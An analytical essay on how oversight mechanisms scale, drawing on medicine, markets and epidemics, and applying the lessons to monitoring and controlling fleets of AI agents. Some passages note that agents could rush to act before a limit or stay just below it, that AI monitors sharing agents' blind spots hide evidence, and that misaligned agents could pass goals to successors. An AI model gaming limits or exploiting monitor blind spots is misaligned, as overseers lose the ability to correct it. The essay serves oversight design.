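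Content moderation has survived at enormous scale by combining automatic decisions, human review of difficult cases and appeals. It also depends on companies and governments tolerating millions of errors, which they do because a mistake such as wrongly deleting a dance video does little harm and can be reversed on appeal.

### What happens to the reviewer

All these arrangements leave the difficult cases to people and assume that they will judge those cases for themselves. Dratsch and colleagues tested this assumption in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 breast scans looked on a standard scale, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of these ratings wrong.

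| Radiologists | Correct when the suggested rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Psychologists call this automation bias, a tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. The radiologists might have been more careful in a clinic, where patients' health would depend on their answers. But almost a third of the suggestions in the main part of the test were wrong, and a reviewer who sees an error once in a thousand cases has much less reason to stay alert.

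Long use of AI may also weaken the skill a reviewer needs when the AI fails. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

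The fall is large, but the study can't show that AI caused it. Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose by about three-quarters, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found earlier without it. Since AI usually raises detection, something else had probably changed as well, such as the mix of patients.

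Better-controlled evidence supports the same conclusion for people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Participants who used the assistant mainly to ask for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. A firm could therefore preserve some skill by changing how its staff use AI, but it would have to accept slower work than if they simply asked for the answer.

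AI can also make reviewers much more productive. The Swedish MASAI trial (Hernström et al., 2025) screened about 106,000 women for breast cancer. Two radiologists normally read every scan. For half of the women, AI first scored each scan for risk, and only the highest-risk scans went to two radiologists, while the rest went to one. With this system, radiologists found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, while doing 44% fewer readings and raising hardly any more false alarms.

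Results in software are promising too. Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on old changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which skilled engineers had missed. The test doesn't show how many false alarms the engineers would have had to read.

The results of the two breast-screening studies are compatible because they used AI differently. The Swedish trial used it mainly to allocate radiologists' time, although it also marked suspicious areas for them. The earlier experiment gave them an AI verdict to accept or reject. Directing reviewers' attention probably harms their independence less than supplying the answer, though neither study compared the two designs directly.

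The Swedish gain is large enough to transform a screening service: two radiologists who could previously read 1,000 scans in a given time can now read about 1,800. The benefit lasts because the number of women due for screening changes slowly. At a software firm, however, the technology that helps reviewers also produces more for them to review. If their work doubled every 3.6 months, the growth would cancel out the same improvement in about three months.

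### A five-second pause

In financial markets, the difficulty is speed more than volume. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Investigators from the two federal market regulators traced the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. A fund had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, at 9% of the recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and began reselling them to one another, which raised the trading volume and so made the program sell faster.

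In one 14-second period, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, though together they bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to rise.

Nobody could have worked out what was happening in five seconds. At Zheng and Meister's rate, a person would have absorbed about 50 bits. The pause worked because it broke the loop between the programs and gave buyers a moment to return, neither of which required anyone to understand the cause. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their report, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the same market on the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to "spoofing", or placing orders with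 the intention of cancelling them. People still dispute how much he contributed to the crash.

Pauses did not help everywhere. Many firms had set their own programs to stop when prices moved sharply, so that staff could assess the situation. Each decision was prudent, but together they removed most of the buyers for individual shares. Some shares in large companies traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. They could do this only because they had a complete record of the trades and the authority to reverse them.

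The market already had a general circuit breaker, a rule that stops all share trading after a steep fall, but prices didn't fall far enough to trigger it. Regulators responded by adding halts for single shares and lowering the general threshold, which is now a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index. The general rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, for 15 minutes each time. People therefore use their judgement in advance, with months to choose the threshold that a machine later applies.

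A badly chosen threshold can do harm. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts in individual shares and funds made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that paused trading briefly after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. The two levels were so close that, once prices neared the first, investors had reason to sell before the second stopped them from trading. The authorities suspended the breaker after it closed the market twice in four days. AI agents that knew a limit could likewise rush to act before reaching it, or learn to stay just below it.

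## What a mechanism would need in order to scale

A circuit breaker stops trading quickly and with little effort, but it stops a justified fall in prices as readily as a panic. Sampling also takes little effort but is slow, and careful human reading takes a lot of work. A mechanism has to meet seven conditions to extend from one clerk to an institution or beyond, and missing even one can make it fail.

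### Overseers the system can afford

Suppose a system of 1,000 members has ten overseers, or 1%, and can afford at most 10%. That ceiling is plausible, since Yang and colleagues note that managers receive 15% of workforce pay in the United States and that regulatory genes account for about 10% of a bacterium's metabolic costs. If the scaling exponent is *b*, the overseers' share grows as size to the power *b* − 1, and the system reaches its ceiling at

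1,000 × 10^(1/(*b* − 1)) members.

With an exponent of 1.28, as for lawyers in American cities, the system reaches the ceiling at about 3.7 million members. With 1.65, the revised estimate for small bacteria, it does so at about 34,500. With an exponent of 1 or less, it never reaches the ceiling. A system that doubled in size every year would get there in about twelve years with an exponent of 1.28 and about five with 1.65.

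Cheaper overseers help much more when the exponent is low. If AI cut the cost of an overseer to a tenth, the system could afford one for every member. It could then afford to grow to nearly 14 billion members at an exponent of 1.28, but only 1.2 million at 1.65. Dividing the system into compartments so that the exponent fell from 1.65 to 1.28 would raise the maximum size more than the tenfold saving would, as long as the remaining oversight was adequate.

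### Less loss at each layer

If every link in a chain loses the same fraction of an instruction's meaning, however small, a long enough chain loses almost all of it. Preserving 90% of the meaning allows each link to lose about 3.5% over three links, but only about 1.2% over nine. But if the first link loses 5% and each later link loses half as much as the one before it, about 90% survives however long the chain becomes.

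Extra layers of approval don't usually improve oversight, and they can make people less careful. Chin and colleagues describe a "Tank Day" promotion that Starbucks Korea launched in May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with an AI-generated slogan that many people took as mocking the country's democracy movement. Seven people had reportedly handled the promotion in a four-stage approval process. Some signed off without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval. A fifth stage would probably not have helped. Having one person outside the process look at the finished advertisement would have been more useful.

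### Correction before harm doubles

If harm doubles every *T* hours and overseers take *D* hours to detect and correct it, the harm grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*T*) before the correction takes effect. If they remove half the harm each round, the total falls from round to round only if *D* is less than *T*.

Suppose a false assumption has reached ten files in a firm's codebase, and agents copying the assumption double the number of affected files every hour. A reviewer needs one hour to find and correct the files, and each layer of approval adds two hours.

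| Layers of approval | Hours until correction | Files affected by then | Share to correct to get back to ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 80 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 320 | 96.9% |
| 3 | 7 | 1,280 | 99.2% |

Each layer quadruples the damage, even if everyone in it makes the right decision.

Control theory gives a related limit. In *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, Middleton and Miller (2007) studied controllers that always apply the same linear rule, so that twice the error gets twice the correction. They proved that if an error grows by itself, there is a limit to the range of delays, from zero upwards, that any one such controller can handle. For a single error growing at rate *r*, Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018) give this limit as 2/*r*, or about 2.9 doubling times, in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*.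 In a bicycle example from *Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019), by Automatic Control LTH at Lund University, the tilt doubles about every 0.27 seconds, so a rider following a fixed linear rule could allow for delays of at most 0.77 seconds.

In theory, a controller whose rule changes over time can tolerate any delay. For a controller with a fixed rule, the limit is about 2.9 doubling times, and Middleton and Miller warn that the controller they used to approach it isn't a practical design. An institution would be wise to keep its delay well below that limit, and one doubling time is a reasonable target.

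For some harms, a response can come too late even if it arrives before the harm has doubled once. Kretzschmar, Rozhnova and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of delays on effectiveness of contact tracing strategies for COVID-19*, modelled an epidemic in which each case infected 1.2 others on average. If about five days pass between one infection and the next, cases double only every 19 days. Yet when people waited three days or more between first symptoms and diagnosis, even perfect tracing couldn't bring the average below one. With immediate tracing, the share of onward infections that health workers could prevent fell from 79.9% with no testing delay to 41.8% with a three-day delay and 4.9% with a seven-day delay, by which time most people had already passed on the virus. An AI agent that has already shared a false claim poses the same problem, because stopping the agent doesn't remove the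 copies of the claim.

Speed also depends on having enough overseers. According to *Contact tracing efficiency, transmission heterogeneity, and accelerating COVID-19 epidemics*, when there were ten times as many contacts as tracers could handle, they reached fewer than 10% of them, and tracing had little effect however soon it began.

Some harms happen too fast for people to intervene. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an intruder moved from one part of a network to another in 27 seconds. Nobody could have noticed the intrusion, judged it, found someone with authority and acted in that time.

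### Disasters too rare to sample

A random sample will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a billion actions, so overseers have to prevent it by design or limit the damage it can do.

Safeguards against a rare disaster are easier to test if they consist of separate barriers. Suppose an agent must get past three barriers to shut down a power grid, and each barrier has held in 3,000 tests without a failure, which suggests a failure rate below one in 1,000. If the barriers fail independently, all three will fail together less than once in a billion attempts. This takes 9,000 tests to show, whereas testing the three barriers together would take about three billion attempts without a disaster. But if 1% of the failures at a barrier come from a cause that disables all three, they could fail together as often as once in 100,000 attempts.

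Barriers also produce warnings, because an agent that gets past one barrier but is stopped by the next has caused a near miss. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to rules in other fields for reporting near misses and acting before harm occurs. European financial regulators add together computer incidents with the same root cause, so that a serious fault that causes many small failures still reaches the reporting threshold. The paper notes that nobody had previously tested such criteria for AI against real incidents.

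Limits on damage have to cover the whole system. If an agent can spend at most 1,000 dollars an hour, a fault that goes unnoticed for eight hours costs at most 8,000 dollars. If ten thousand agents share the fault, it can cost 80 million dollars.

### Overseers with different faults

Adding overseers helps little if they miss the same things. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that, for this reason, using AI to verify AI produces false confidence. Overseers' independence also depends on who decides what they see.

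*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects figures that Anthropic has published about its internal agents. AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand. After further automatic filtering and summarising, people read about 50 of them. If the monitors have the same blind spot as the agents, those people will never see the evidence.

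Suppose the company also had people read 50 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts a week. After a year without finding a problem, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 870 unflagged transcripts contained a problem. But the agents produce between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, so the monitors could still be missing up to roughly 60,000 to 115,000 problems every week, about as many as they flag. Random checks of this size could reveal only common faults in the monitors.

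An overseer should also not be designed by the system it oversees. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which AI agents with the wrong goals help train and evaluate their successors and pass those goals on. They report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. A company therefore could not rely on those tests to find out whether such a cycle had begun, though the result doesn't show that one has.

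### A loss for whoever drops it

A mechanism can scale only if those who could abandon it expect to lose more than they would save by doing so. The saving may grow as AI gets faster. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models spend about 80% of session time waiting for human input. At that rate, a 100-minute session has 80 minutes of waiting and 20 minutes of AI work, so removing the people would make it five times as fast. If the AI's work later took 10 minutes and the waiting still took 80, removing them would make it nine times as fast.

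So a penalty large enough one year might be too small the next. The calculation somewhat overstates the temptation, because much of the waiting is probably for instructions and a company can run other sessions in the meantime.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes an incentive for oversight that could grow with the amount of work AI agents do. Companies would sell insured results, and the law would make them pay for extreme failures as well as ordinary ones. A firm that had to pay for its agents' mistakes would have a reason to check their work. This is promising for losses that the firm or its insurer can pay, but not for disasters that would bankrupt both.

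### Detecting and replacing a failed overseer

A mechanism can stop working while everyone involved keeps doing their job. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) reports that 15,861 records of positive COVID-19 tests in England failed to transfer from the laboratory system to the contact-tracing system in September 2020. Tracers couldn't notice cases that never reached them. Comparing the totals in the two systems would have revealed the gap, and that check is no harder with a million records than with a thousand.

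Most failures of judgement are harder to detect than missing records. Chan and colleagues propose retrospectives in which a company works out how each known defect got past its reviewers. These can improve a mechanism, but only after someone has found a defect. An organisation's confidence in its oversight is a poor substitute for such checks. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites an industry survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence in governing their AI agents but actively monitored only 47.1% of them.

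Someone must also have the power to stop a failing system, and a replacement must be available. The same paper cites a finding that 42% of organisations give authority over AI to a single role, whose holder often can't halt a deployment. Chin and colleagues suggest that organisations give AI systems responsibility in small, reversible steps, demote any that do worse than what they replaced, and keep a fallback.

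*The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) argues that an AI system should be no larger than a community can replace. The community must be able to understand, modify and if necessary dismantle the system, and the paper holds that real oversight is impossible once the system outgrows the community's capacity to govern it. The idea comes from the social critic Ivan Illich, who thought that tools beyond a certain scale come to dominate their users. The requirement seems too demanding as a strict rule, since no town could dismantle the national electricity grid it relies on, yet engineers correct faults in the grid every day. The idea is more useful as a warning about systems that nobody at any level could replace.

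### Six kinds of mechanism

The tables below judge how well six kinds of mechanism meet the seven conditions at large scale.

| Condition | Direct human review | Sampling with penalties | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | No: every action needs a reader | Yes: sample size need not grow with volume | Partly: affordable if departments rarely affect one another |
| Accuracy | Partly: no layers, but readers may not understand the work | Yes for common faults: inspectors see the work directly | Partly: each layer can misread instructions |
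| Speed | No: reading takes minutes or hours | No: inspection usually follows the act | No: each layer adds delay |
| Rare disasters | Partly: reviewers see everything but lose concentration | No: the sample will miss them | Partly: leaders can forbid known dangers, but reports omit odd details |
| Independence | Partly: people err differently from AI unless it suggests the answer | Yes, if the inspected party doesn't choose or pay the inspector | Partly: superiors rely on subordinates' reports |
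| Incentive | No: skipping a review saves time at once | Yes, if expected penalties exceed savings | Partly: managers answer to those above, but the top may answer to nobody |
| Correction | Partly: a second reader can find misses | Yes: others can repeat an inspection | Partly: bad news may not reach those who can act |

| Condition | Nested AI oversight | Markets and liability | Limits on what systems may do |
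|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Yes: copies are cheap, though people must test them | Yes: buyers and injured parties do much of the checking | Yes: software can apply a limit to every action |
| Accuracy | Partly: long chains help only where checking is easier than evading | Partly: prices omit harm that nobody pays for | Yes for clear rules: no chain has to interpret them |
| Speed | Yes: overseers work as fast as agents | Partly: prices move quickly, but lawsuits take years | Yes: the limit applies before or during the act |
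| Rare disasters | Partly: AI can read everything but may have blind spots | No: the largest losses exceed what firms can pay | Partly: limits stop only dangers that someone foresaw |
| Independence | No: models often make the same mistakes | Partly: insurers risk their own money but may use the same models | Yes, if the system can't alter the limit |
| Incentive | Partly: it is cheap to keep, but a lenient overseer is cheaper | Yes, where a solvent firm pays for traceable harm | No: owners gain speed by lifting the limit |
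| Correction | Partly: planted faults reveal some misses, but a new model may repeat them | Partly: bad insurers fail, but only after the damage | Partly: limits are easy to change, but a gap can stay hidden |

Since none of the six mechanisms meets every condition, an institution has to combine them. Limits could contain the fastest and most serious failures, sampling could measure the common ones, and AI overseers could read what people have no time to read. Penalties would give the owners a reason to keep all three. But if the same AI model sets the limits, chooses the sample and reviews the work, one fault in that model could defeat the whole combination.

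### Conditions that conflict

The faster oversight has to act, the less time there is for human judgement. An institution can let software act first and have people review the decision afterwards. This lets the software disconnect an intruder in seconds, but it might also disconnect a hospital by mistake. Automatic action is safest where it is easy to undo, so a system might pause a payment automatically but require a person's approval to cancel it.

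Additional safeguards can also slow correction. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that extra layers of AI governance make intervention slower and less coherent, partly because several bodies have a role and none has clear authority. This is a hypothesis, not a measured result, but the example of the copied files shows why it could be true. An institution can avoid some of the delay by letting any one overseer stop a system and requiring several to restart it, though this leads to more false alarms.

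Dividing agents into compartments reduces useful contact as well as harmful contact. A firm loses little if it groups together the agents that need each other, but it may not know in advance which ones those are. A new product, for example, could depend on a connection that nobody has thought of yet.

Penalties can discourage the reports that correction relies on. A firm that expects a fine for every near miss will report fewer of them. To avoid this, American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. An AI regulator could do the same for near misses and keep its penalties for concealment.

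### Requirements that others have proposed

Most published lists of requirements concern a single AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) asks an organisation to describe the oversight task, its goals and risks, the tools that support it, who carries it out, and how they report and escalate problems. This is a sensible specification for one system, and it lists limited resources as a constraint. But an organisation could complete the description for each of 10,000 agents without learning whether it had enough resources to oversee them all, or what the agents might do together.

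*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* covers safeguards against civilisational risks, including limits on autonomy and access, layered authorisation, monitoring, international coordination and preserving the means of recovery after a disaster. Recovery matters because even a mechanism that meets all seven conditions will sometimes fail. Requiring layered authorisation before a dangerous act can prevent it, but the requirement could be harmful if it also applied to overseers trying to stop one.

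Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, think people's own judgement has to scale. They want education at every level to teach people to notice when an AI system needs scrutiny, so that oversight spreads through society instead of depending on a few institutions. This could improve detection, especially of harms that experts overlook. But a person who notices a problem still needs some way to stop it, and schools change far more slowly than AI. Xie and Cullen's framework has also not yet been validated empirically.

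Chin and colleagues make recommendations for humanity as a whole, based on the four things they think control requires:

- Setting goals: humanity should change its goals for AI gradually, with time to see whether people benefit. They suggest that the slowness of bodies such as the United Nations may be an advantage here.
- A working control loop: states should be extremely cautious about giving AI a part in decisions about war, even if they think their rivals are doing so.
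- Requisite variety: societies should avoid depending on a few AI companies, three of which supplied an estimated 88% of businesses' paid access to language models by late 2025. Governments could support new competitors and impose duties that increase with a company's importance to the wider system.
- Goal alignment: where AI recommendations are changing someone's beliefs very quickly, platforms might slow them down. Outside reviewers would check random samples of AI's influence on society, and regulators could step in if it was shifting opinion too far or too fast.

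These recommendations begin with what people want, which the seven conditions leave out. A mechanism could be affordable, fast and independent but still enforce a bad goal. But Chin and colleagues say little about how the cost of oversight grows or how quickly mistakes must be corrected. They prefer slow decisions, though correction can still be fast if people agree on the limits in advance. Their riskiest proposal is to slow changes in belief, because a government could use the same power against its critics.

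Banking offers a precedent for duties that grow with size. After the financial crisis of 2008, international regulators began sorting the world's most important banks into five levels, with stricter capital requirements at each. They keep the top level empty to discourage banks from growing into it. A similar scheme for AI would make companies pay more as the world came to depend on them, which would address both cost and incentive. Banks accept these duties because national authorities can fine them or withdraw their licences. Governments could give AI regulators similar powers at home, but a worldwide scheme would depend on enforcement by the states where the largest AI companies are based, and those states might have the most to lose from enforcing it.
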